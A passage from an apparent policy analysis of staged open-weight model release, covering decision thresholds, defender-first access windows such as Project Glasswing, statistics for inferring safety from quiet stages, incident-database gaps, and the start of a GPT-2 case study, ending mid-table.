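In the higher-risk case, with a 20% chance of danger, immediate release is worth 80 − 120 = −40 points. Suppose defenders use a stage to halve the loss from a dangerous release, from 600 points to 300. Release is then worth 80 − 60 = 20 points. The model is as likely to be dangerous as before, but the decision threshold has risen from 14.3% to 25%, so the developer should publish. The same is true if defenders reduce the loss by any amount greater than a third.

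The lower-risk developer would publish in any case. A test helps this developer only if it might stop the release, but preparation helps without changing the decision. If preparation halves the loss, the value of release rises from 30 points to 60. If the effects of release fade by 10% a month, the developer could wait up to about 6.6 months for that improvement. Defenders would have to cut the loss by about 6% to justify a delay of one month, 19% for three months and 44% for six.

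A stage can also provide both information and time to prepare. The table uses the stage with 50% power and 5% false warnings, and leaves out the cost of delay.

| What the stage provides | Value at 10% risk | Value at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| No stage | 30 | 0 (withhold) |
| Information only | 55.5 | 16 |
| Preparation only | 60 | 20 |
| Both | 70.5 | 46 |

At 20% risk, a warning and defenders' preparation are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Release falls 40 points short at that risk, and either one alone must make up the shortfall before it produces any gain, while together they have to make it up only once. At 10% risk, their gains partly overlap, because a warning prevents less harm once defenders have halved the loss.

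Preparation also remains useful if another developer publishes first. Testing one model may reveal little about a rival's, but once a flaw is repaired, attackers cannot exploit it with either model.

The developer should count only the improvement that the delay makes possible. Waiting gains nothing if defenders would have made the same repairs just as quickly after publication, and it makes things worse if they would have worked faster with the weights on their own machines.

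### Whether the world is ready

Thinking Machines, which publishes weights itself, has adopted this view. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) makes release depend on both the safety of the model and the readiness of the "ecosystem" around it. The company describes readiness as layers of defence, with organisations repairing their own systems early or catching attacks in progress, and researchers developing tools that let AI models strengthen defences on a large scale. A model that is too risky today may become less risky as these defences improve, even if the model itself does not change.

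Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders need to work with capable models to build defences, but that each expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse the models. It proposes widening access in steps, using monitored APIs, hosted fine-tuning (further training on the developer's servers) and vetting of defenders. It also wants the stages to move quickly, because lessons from one generation of models may be out of date by the next. At each step it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

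Preparation can extend beyond software. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, argue that technical safeguards will always leave some potential for misuse, so societies must also become more resilient. They want operators of power grids and nuclear plants to meet stronger cybersecurity standards, and companies that make DNA to screen orders more rigorously. They also suggest that AI safety institutes exchange information with bodies that already deal with particular threats, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

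Some of these defences take much longer to put in place than others. A browser maker may repair a flaw in weeks, while stricter DNA screening requires agreement among many companies and governments and could take years. A six-week stage might therefore prepare the world for a model that finds browser flaws but do almost nothing to prepare it for one that helps design pathogens. Anyone who proposes a delay for preparation should say which defence will improve, who will do the work and how long it will take.

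### The precedent of vulnerability disclosure

Software security already has a customary delay of this kind. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and gives it time, often 90 days, to prepare a fix before publishing the details. The economists Arora, Telang and Xu worked out the best length for this delay in 2008. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as a deadline long enough for the maker to fix the flaw but short enough to push the maker to act.

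The delay protects users only if attackers do not already know about the flaw, if the maker can repair it before someone else finds it, and if attackers need longer to learn from the repair than users need to install it. Attackers can learn from a repair by comparing the old and new versions of a program to locate the flaw. Landolt and colleagues report that this used to take days or weeks and can now take hours. AI also makes it easier for several people to find the same flaw independently. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the useful head start now comes from giving defenders a better model first, and that keeping individual flaws secret protects users less than it used to.

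They test this idea with a mathematical game in which an AI laboratory decides how long defenders have a new model before attackers get it. Defenders must find a flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers need only find the flaw and write code that exploits it, or work backwards from a repair that has already shipped. Each step has a fixed chance of succeeding in any week, so a step with a 25% chance takes four weeks on average.

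We can see why the order of access matters by adding up the average times for a single flaw, using the game's estimates for two of Anthropic's models.

| Who has which model | Attackers have a working exploit | Defenders ship a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Both have the older Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have the newer Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only defenders have Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

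The newer model speeds up both attackers and defenders, but attackers still finish first if everyone gets it at the same time. They also have longer to do damage, because users take about nine more weeks to install a repair, however good the model is. If defenders get the model alone, they release a repair before attackers finish. In a version with two flaws, the best period of defender-only access is 24 weeks, which reduces attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 a week.

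The figure of 168 days is fragile. With only one flaw, the best window is 84 days. Landolt and colleagues had one language model, GPT-5.1, play five kinds of security expert and estimate the weekly success rates from test results. They also had to assume a cost of delay, and chose one from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the longest possible. Their case for giving defenders the model first is firmer, because that policy was best in 80% to 95% of the random variations they tried, depending on the new model.

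The comparison between models and flaws also has a limit. One software maker is usually responsible for a flaw, so a deadline puts pressure on the organisation that can fix it, but a capable model may expose flaws in thousands of programs, and no single organisation is responsible for repairing them all.

### Giving Mythos Preview to defenders first

In April 2026, Anthropic gave defenders first access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was much better than earlier ones at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits. It offered the model through hosted services, so it could still withdraw access.

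Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Anthropic also expected other companies to develop comparable models soon. In the project's first weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

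Fixes to open-source software came more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance, apparently counting flaws of every severity, gives 97 fixes for 1,596 reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write fixes.

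The count was low partly because most of the 90-day period had yet to pass and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. But Anthropic also admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that the company was asking the public to trust data it wouldn't release. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws.

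Later evidence counters part of this criticism. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a US government assessment in which Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on a test of writing exploits, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. But that test measures exploiting flaws more than finding them, and Anthropic itself says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws.

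Mosk also studied 13 companies and organisations with early access, comparing the flaws they disclosed between October 2025 and September 2026 with those disclosed by 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from the model. Disclosures by the group with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per member each month, and disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. The flaws that members found themselves rose from about 4 to 32 per member each month, and the extra disclosures did not come from a backlog of old reports.

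The Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison, because most are smaller and they follow different disclosure rules. The increase was only about 40% relative to 26 large firms from other countries. But that comparison had to stop in May, before Anthropic widened the programme and before much of the rise happened.

The extra discoveries did not noticeably slow repairs. Software makers fixed flaws reported by one outside programme about as quickly as before, and distributors of the Linux operating system still passed on repairs in a median of one day. But Mosk could measure only disclosed flaws. His estimate comes to roughly 470 extra disclosures a month for the whole group, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic and its partners reported finding within weeks. He also could not see whether users installed the repairs. The evidence therefore shows that some defenders used the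 window to produce more repairs, but not how much safer it made people's computers.

In June, Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. By then, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it had begun to shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the repaired software into use.

### Who is delayed

Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers can't get the new model, or anything like it, until the window closes. Commey drops this assumption in his model of how release policies affect society as a whole. He compares four policies:

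- controlled access, with the model hosted or limited to approved users
- a defender-first window, followed by publication of the weights
- immediate publication of weights with safeguards
- immediate publication with minimal restrictions

Three groups respond to these policies. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can get around restrictions, while opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is freely available. Defenders are numerous and scattered, and many have few resources.

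While the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated attackers and defenders each look for a substitute. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant yearly rate, so its average wait is 1 divided by that rate. He uses rates of 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Whenever the attackers' rate is higher, they have a capable model for more of the withholding period, on average, than defenders do.

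The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−rate × t). At the assumed rates, the chance after one year is 39% for sophisticated attackers and 50% for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it immediately therefore adds more to defenders' expected capability at that point than to sophisticated attackers'. But it also gives opportunistic attackers nearly the model's full capability.

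The side that gains more from publication can also change. If attackers found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, publication would add almost four times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders'.

### The reversal threshold

Controlled access stops sophisticated attackers only until they find a substitute, so it prevents less harm the faster they find one. In a simplified version of the model, Commey calculates the rate at which publication becomes the better policy:

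reversal threshold = r × k ÷ (1 − k)

Here r is the yearly discount rate, which gives less weight to later benefits and harms. To find k, the developer estimates how much worse publication would be than controlled access if sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute. The developer then divides this estimate by the total harm those attackers would do if they had the model from the start.

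Commey sets r at 0.35. If k is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35, so publication is better when attackers need less than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If k is 0.8, the threshold is 1.4, and publication is better when they need less than about 8.6 months.

In some cases there is no threshold, because the speed at which attackers find substitutes doesn't change which option is better. If k is 1 or more, controlled access is better at any speed, perhaps because publication would enable a great deal of opportunistic misuse. Speed also makes no difference if publication would be better even when attackers had no substitutes. The argument that attackers will get the capability anyway is therefore incomplete without an estimate of the other harms and benefits.

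### The chance that a window works

A defender-first window gives a real head start only if the selected defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Commey gives the probability as:

chance of success = m ÷ (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s) × T))

Here m is the yearly rate at which defenders finish deploying protection, s is the yearly rate at which attackers find substitutes, and T is the length of the window in years. The part before the multiplication sign is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The part after it is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

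With slow defenders (m = 0.5) and fast attackers (s = 4), a one-year window has about an 11% chance of success. Extending the window indefinitely would hardly help, because defenders would win a race with no time limit only one time in nine. The table compares this case with two others, including Commey's baseline.

| Length of the window | Baseline: m = 2.5, s = 0.95 | Faster attackers: m = 2.5, s = 4 | Slow defenders, fast attackers: m = 0.5, s = 4 |
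|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | 9% | 2% |
| 3 months | 42% | 31% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 37% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 38% | 11% |
| No limit | 72% | 38% | 11% |

A very short window rarely works even when attackers are slow, because defenders don't have time to finish. When attackers are fast, helping defenders deploy faster is worth much more than extending the window.

To apply these probabilities to the invented example, suppose a successful window halves the loss from a dangerous release and a failed one leaves it unchanged. If the higher-risk developer commits to publishing regardless of the outcome, publication is worthwhile only if the window has more than a two-thirds chance of success. At 70%, it is worth about 2 points, before any loss from delay. If the developer instead publishes only after confirming that the defences are in place, the same 70% chance makes the plan worth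 about 14 points. Even an 11% chance would make it worth about 2 points, because the developer withholds the weights if the window fails.

The lower-risk developer loses more by delaying. At Commey's baseline rates, and with the effects of release fading by 10% a month, the best window is about six weeks, which gains only about 2 points over immediate release.

### Which policy comes out best

Commey compares all four policies using a fuller model in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate harm. He calculates the results for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the speed of substitution, the amount of opportunistic misuse, the value of wider access and the harm from being unable to recall the weights.

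| Policy | Share of the 2,048 combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Immediate publication with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Immediate publication with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities, because Commey assumed the inputs and their ranges instead of measuring them. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them. The defender-first window was best 642 times, but its lead was negligible in 118 of those.

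Controlled access was best in only 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2% of those with the most. That share fell from 25.3% to 12.9% when sophisticated attackers found substitutes faster. Larger benefits from wider access reduced it even more, from 31.5% to 6.5%. A developer that wants to use this model should therefore estimate opportunistic misuse and lost benefits as carefully as how quickly its most capable adversaries would find substitutes.

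In Commey's baseline case, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, which does slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards. He warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, since it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. He also lists six quantities that nobody has adequately measured, including how long each group takes to find a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection.

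### Making defenders use the time

The simplest objection to a window is that defenders may not use it. A bank may postpone expensive repairs if its customers would bear most of the losses from an attack. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models this problem with a bank and an attacker that both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to break in.

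Liability for harm gives the bank a reason to use the time the window provides. A bank that pays for all the damage from a breach will search harder than one that pays for only part. In Gans's model, the best level of liability never falls as the window gets longer, and if the window is long enough, the bank should bear the full cost. But when delay is costly for everyone else, a shorter window with partial liability may be better. Depending on these costs, the best policy may also be to withhold the model or release it immediately.

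These results hold when the bank starts with few exposed flaws, but a hospital running old software may start with many. They also apply best to an organisation that can pay for its own repairs. Liability would do little to help a volunteer who maintains a free program and already has more reports of flaws than he can handle.

A release date could also put pressure on defenders, as it does in vulnerability disclosure. Commey prefers to end the window when certain results are achieved, such as tested repairs and protected systems. This avoids publishing weights before defenders are ready, but it weakens the pressure on them, and a software maker that would prefer the model never be released has a reason to delay its repairs. A developer could combine the two approaches by announcing a date on which it will check the repairs and decide whether to publish. It would have to be willing to withhold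 the weights if the repairs were missing, but also to publish them if one slow organisation was holding up everyone else.

### Attackers may hurry

Preparation can also change what attackers do. In Gans's model, an attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws searches faster to find one first. The bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents, which is why full liability isn't always best. An attacker who already knows of a flaw may use it sooner if defenders are about to repair it during the delay.

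Repairs also create a risk, because attackers can study them and strike before users install them, but Mosk found no sign that Glasswing's extra disclosures led to extra attacks. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the group's newly disclosed flaws each month within three months of disclosure. The proportion exploited fell only because the group disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking. Mosk concludes in the abstract that AI helped defenders fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". This is true of the extra flaws, but the number of successful exploits had not yet fallen.

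Six months may be too short to see a reduction, because attackers had probably prepared many of their exploits before the launch. The numbers are also too small to reveal a moderate rise or fall, though Mosk could rule out a doubling. The attackers he studied did not have Mythos Preview. Researchers and others published working exploit code for the extra flaws about as often as for earlier ones, so attackers with better tools or more staff would have had plenty of code to work from.

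### Defenders outside the group

A developer that selects defenders will leave most of them out. Commey assumes in his baseline that a defender-first window reaches about half as much of the defensive effort as public weights would. The launch partners in Project Glasswing were all based in the United States, and Chinese and Russian firms could not join at any point. Independent researchers, who find many of the flaws in large companies' software, didn't get the model either.

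Such a programme can protect more people than its membership suggests. When Microsoft or Apple repairs an operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people in countries whose companies have no access. Mosk also found an indirect benefit. Outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing group's software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in software from other non-Chinese companies. Part of this change may continue an earlier trend, but it suggests that researchers moved to software where they faced less competition from Mythos Preview.

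These benefits don't reach an organisation that writes its own software or can't install updates quickly. Such an organisation may be able to prepare with weaker models that are already public. In three weeks, business customers of an Anthropic security tool used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to repair over 2,100 flaws, far more than open-source maintainers had repaired with reports from Mythos Preview. The businesses were fixing their own code and had staff to do it. Many defenders outside the group may benefit more from paid help with writing and testing repairs than from early access to the best model.

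## What silence between stages shows

If a developer sees no misuse during a stage, the strength of that evidence for the model's safety depends on the stage's power, which is the chance that it would produce a warning if the model were dangerous. The examples so far have assumed a value for this power, but a real developer has to estimate it from the number of incidents a dangerous model would cause and the share of them the developer would notice.

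### The chance of seeing nothing

Suppose a dangerous model would cause, on average, k incidents that the developer would detect during the stage. Divide the stage into n very short periods, each with a k ÷ n chance of a detected incident. If the incidents are independent, the chance that every period passes without one is (1 − k ÷ n)^n. As the periods get shorter, this approaches e^(−k), where e is about 2.718. So, for a dangerous model:

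chance of a quiet stage = e^(−k)

power = 1 − e^(−k)

Even if the developer should expect one detectable incident, a dangerous model has a 37% chance of getting through the stage without any.

Assume for now that a safe model never produces a warning. The higher-risk developer, which starts with a 20% chance of danger, can publish after a quiet stage only if the power is above one third. That requires e^(−k) to be below two thirds, or k to be above about 0.41.

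To find k, the developer multiplies the number of incidents it would expect by the share it would detect. If a dangerous model would cause 0.5 incidents during the stage and the developer would detect 40% of them, k is 0.2 and the power is only 18%. A quiet stage then lowers the probability of danger from 20% to 17%, still above the decision threshold of 14.3%. The developer should withhold the weights whether or not it sees an incident, so the stage has no value.

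The table shows how quickly this changes as k rises. It leaves out the cost of delay.

| Detectable incidents expected from a dangerous model (k) | Power | Probability of danger after a quiet stage, starting from 20% | Value of the stage at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | 17.0% | 0 |
| 0.41 | 34% | 14.2% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 63% | 8.4% | 35.9 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.2% | 74.0 |

The lower-risk developer publishes unless it sees an incident. Even the weakest of these stages is therefore worth about 11 points to it, because the stage gives it an 18% chance of avoiding an average loss of 60 points.

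A developer can raise k by running a longer stage or by detecting more of what happens. In the example where k is 0.2, the higher-risk developer would need to make the stage slightly more than twice as long or raise its detection rate from 40% to just over 81%. Better detection costs money but doesn't delay the release.

The formula can exaggerate the power when k is uncertain. Suppose half of all dangerous models would cause two detectable incidents on average, and the other half would cause none. The overall average is one, which suggests a power of 63%, but the true figure is 43%, because extra incidents from the first half can't reveal a danger in the second. Clustered incidents have the same effect. If one criminal group would be responsible for most of the attacks, the developer will probably see either several or none.

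### The rule of three

Often a developer knows how many people used its model during a stage but has no estimate of k. Doctors face the same problem when a treatment hasn't yet caused a serious reaction. In their 1983 medical paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n independent cases, the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate is about 3 ÷ n.

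The 3 comes from the formula for a quiet stage. If the true rate were 3 ÷ n, we would expect 3 events, and the chance of seeing none would be e^(−3), or about 5%. At any higher rate, that chance would be even smaller. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule for samples of more than 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations without any deaths or complications.

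Suppose 1,000 people use a model during a stage and the developer finds no misuse. The upper limit on the misuse rate is then 0.3% per user. If a million similar people later download the weights, a rate at that limit would produce about 3,000 cases. These figures assume the developer would have noticed every case during the stage. If it would have noticed only 40% of them, the limit rises to 0.75%, which would produce about 7,500 cases.

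The limit is the worst rate reasonably compatible with the silence, so a developer shouldn't treat it as a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example in which an established contrast agent, a substance used in radiology, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has the reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's rate could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old one's. A doctor who used that figure to choose between them would reject the new agent only because few patients had received it.

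Winkler and his colleagues would start from what doctors already believe. If doctors expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, with a 5% chance that it is more than five times as risky, the 167 uneventful cases reduce the estimated rate to about 0.02%. That large fall depends on the exact form of the starting belief. Even the standard starting beliefs meant to represent no prior knowledge give upper limits ranging from almost zero to 1.8% for the same 167 patients. A developer therefore still has to estimate the initial danger, however many users it has counted without incident.

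Pessimistic figures can also lead to a less cautious decision. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. By the rule of three, the false positive rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000, which would give her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. The best estimate of the rate was lower and gave her a 5.3% chance. Similarly, a developer that assumes the highest plausible rate of false warnings will take a real warning too lightly.

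The number of users in a stage can be a poor guide to how much it has tested for deliberate misuse. If one person in 10,000 would try to use the model for an attack, a random group of 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including such a person. Such a stage would probably show only how the model behaves when nobody is trying to do harm with it.

### Why the real power is often lower

Misuse takes time to develop. Someone has to adapt the model, build tools around it and find victims, and the developer then has to hear about it. Solaiman and colleagues expected it to take a long time to build GPT-2 into a working malicious application. Suppose a dangerous model would cause 0.25 detected incidents a month once misuse is under way. If misuse began immediately, a four-month stage would have a k of 1 and a power of 63%. If nobody can do harm in the first three months, only the last month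 counts, and the power is 22%.

The lag depends on the kind of harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, a researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and the project was still in its early phases. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researcher meant any harm, but someone who did would have needed at least as long. A two-month stage could reveal the first kind of misuse but end well before the second had any visible result.

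If the developer has published the weights of a smaller version, it has no logs of how people use them and must rely on forums, researchers, victims and the press. A case from Mali shows how much it could miss. According to Anthropic, a consultant there used Claude to write the software for a state surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on other AI models on local machines, so it kept running after the consultant's account was banned. If the consultant had also used a downloaded model for the programming, no AI company would have had a record of it.

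Early users may also behave differently from later ones. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos-class models in the period its report covers. But it had offered Mythos only to selected partners, and Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was open to the public for only about two months of that period. The bird-flu researcher used two of Anthropic's weaker models because the safeguards on the stronger ones block that kind of work. The silence on the strongest models is therefore some evidence that the restrictions worked, but it doesn't show what people would do with unrestricted weights.

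Some attackers may wait for a stronger model, or for a copy that nobody monitors. Anyone who misuses a hosted model risks losing the account and exposing the plan, and can avoid both risks by waiting if the weights are due in a few weeks. It is hard to know how many attackers think this far ahead. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, all without success, so at least some attackers badly want the next model. But criminals who can make money with the current model have little reason to wait. Waiting therefore probably hides a larger share of the rare, carefully planned attacks than of ordinary ones.

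Finally, a smaller or older model may be incapable of the dangerous task. Anthropic says that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were clearly too weak to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, and that it can no longer say this with certainty about its newest models. Years without a biological incident involving the older models would therefore be almost no evidence about the newer ones. If only half the possible dangers would appear in the smaller version, the power of the stage can't exceed 50%, however long it lasts. With a k of 1 for the dangers that do appear, the power is about 32%, just too low for the higher-risk developer.

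### What developers detect on their own servers

Hosted access gives a developer a much better chance of seeing misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to study. Misuse this common would be hard to miss entirely. But nobody knows how many similar accounts escaped notice, so a developer can't use these counts to work out the detection rate it needs to calculate k.

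Some cases were found only with outside help. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who were already following it. The company can often see such an operation while its members are planning and writing, but not once they publish the material elsewhere. It then relies on public reporting and data from other companies.

Attackers also divide their work among several AI models. OpenAI saw this increasingly often in 2025, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes people using different models at different points in an operation. Each developer may then see only a part that looks harmless. Anthropic had the same difficulty with a buyer obtaining goods for Russian defence customers, because each request for a price or a supplier looked routine.

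A developer that detects something suspicious may not know whether to count it as a warning. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform used a service that kept no record of the content, and the platform's developer later routed biology questions to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator returned within days. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company did not know whether anyone intended to turn the research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details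 how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

### What incident databases miss

After publishing weights, a developer relies much more on other people to report incidents. Several public databases collect these reports, but their totals depend heavily on how they collect them. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A separate OECD monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. A developer that looked only at the first database would therefore judge a quiet month by a much lower count.

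*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters that an incident must pass before it reaches a database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the incident must fit the database's definition. If each filter let through 80% of the incidents that reached it, 26% would pass all six. To reach the 40% detection rate in the invented example, each filter would have to let through about 86%.

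Some kinds of incidents are more likely to be reported than others. A chatbot that says something shocking to an American user will probably make the news, while governments may suppress reports of incidents related to terrorism. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which studied 1,901 incidents, notes that databases that rely on press coverage contain too many cases involving large, English-speaking companies. A small developer might therefore see no reports about its model mainly because few journalists have heard of it.

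Reporting also changes over time. Journalists may write about more incidents when AI is attracting attention and fewer once a type of failure has become routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that underreporting is by far the larger problem, and notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. A developer with few reported incidents may have a safe model or a small monitoring team, and the count alone doesn't show which.

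### Harms that a quiet stage can rule out

Supporters of staging can reply that silence is strong evidence against frequent harms, even if the monitoring is poor. *Missing data as data* uses burglary as an example. If 99% of a city's residents report that they haven't been burgled, burglary must be rare, but the same report from only 10% leaves much more doubt. A hosted stage open to the public can include enough people for silence to be strong evidence against common kinds of misuse.

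The next table gives the power of a stage for harms of different frequencies, assuming the developer detects 40% of cases and the stage's users resemble later users.

| How often the harm occurs | 1,000 users | 10,000 users | 1 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per 500 users | 55% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Once per 10,000 users | 4% | 33% | Over 99.9% |
| Once per million users | 0.04% | 0.4% | 33% |

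Two dangerous models can therefore have the same expected harm but leave very different evidence. Suppose the 600 points lost to a dangerous release come from 600 small frauds, and 1% of them would happen during the stage. The developer would expect six frauds and detect 2.4 of them on average, so the power is 91%. If all 600 points instead come from one large attack with a 1% chance of happening during the stage, the power is only 0.4%. The higher-risk developer could publish after a quiet stage in the first case but not in the second.

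The reply is most convincing for spam, common scams and offensive output. Many people can cause these harms quickly, the victims often complain, and even a fairly weak model may be enough. Cyberattacks are harder to judge. They can happen within hours, but a careful group may conceal them, and a victim who discovers the intrusion may never learn which model the attacker used. A quiet stage can do very little to rule out a biological weapons attack, which would be rare and slow to prepare. For the catastrophic loss of 10,000 points, which required 96% power, k would have to exceed about 3.2.

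Some frequent harms also escape notice. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slowly accumulating harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that anyone would report. Such a harm could affect thousands of people during a stage while the incident count stayed at zero. To detect it, a developer would have to follow a group of users over time and ask how they were doing.

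### The comparison with drug safety

Drug regulators have long dealt with harms too rare to appear in a trial. A drug may reach the market after tests on a few thousand people, which will probably miss a side effect that strikes one patient in 20,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the rule of three to put an upper limit on such a risk, and can calculate it separately for different ages or sexes. A developer could similarly calculate separate limits for ordinary users and security specialists, so that a large number of ordinary users would not hide how few specialists had tried the model.

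Monitoring continues after a drug is approved. One study, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, was designed to follow 1,250 patients given the painkiller methoxyflurane. If none had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases whatever drug the patients received, so they added a comparison group of similar size and a further group of 10,000 patients from a different period.

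AI developers also need comparison groups, because some people misuse every popular product. A developer has to check whether misuse is more frequent or more serious than it was with earlier models, so it has to monitor the new and earlier models in the same way. If it improves its monitoring just before the new model appears, it may record more incidents even if the model is no more dangerous.

Regulators also advise drug companies not to use voluntary reports from doctors and patients to calculate how often a side effect occurs. The AI incident databases are much more like these reports than like a study with a known number of patients, so developers should be at least as careful with them. The databases can help reveal a new kind of harm, but a search that finds no incidents is weak evidence that the harm is rare.

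When a study reports that a treatment had no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. A developer can test how thoroughly it looks for misuse by having testers carry out harmless imitations without warning the monitoring team, and counting how many the team finds. It can calculate how many users it needs before the stage begins. To rule out, with 95% confidence, a harm that occurs once per 10,000 users, a developer that detects 40% of cases needs about 75,000 users. If it can't recruit that many within an acceptable delay, it knows in advance that silence won't rule out the harm at that confidence level.

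Even a well-planned stage will have less power to detect harm than a drug study of the same size, because people who misuse a model may hide it or wait for a stronger version. Developers also can't restrict or withdraw published weights if a rare harm is reported later, as regulators can with a drug. For harms too rare or too slow to appear during the stage, the developer therefore needs to test directly what the full model can do.

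## What past staged releases taught

Developers have checked models for dangers in two ways before publishing the weights. Some released a weaker version or opened hosted access and watched what people did, while others tested the full model in private. Five releases between 2019 and 2026, all of models that anyone could eventually download, show how much developers can learn from each method. The cases differ in what the developer was unsure about, what it learned by waiting, whether this changed its decision and what was lost because of the delay.

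GPT-2 is the best documented of the five, because OpenAI explained its reasons at each step.

### How GPT-2 came to have stages

OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model and publishing a much smaller one for researchers to experiment with. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with faked or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI did not start with a schedule of stages. It called its decision an experiment, admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly in six months.

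OpenAI therefore began with the same default as the higher-risk developer in the invented example, which was to withhold the weights unless it learned something reassuring. It changed its position on the largest version over the following months.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's position on the largest version |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Withhold it and discuss the strategy again in six months |
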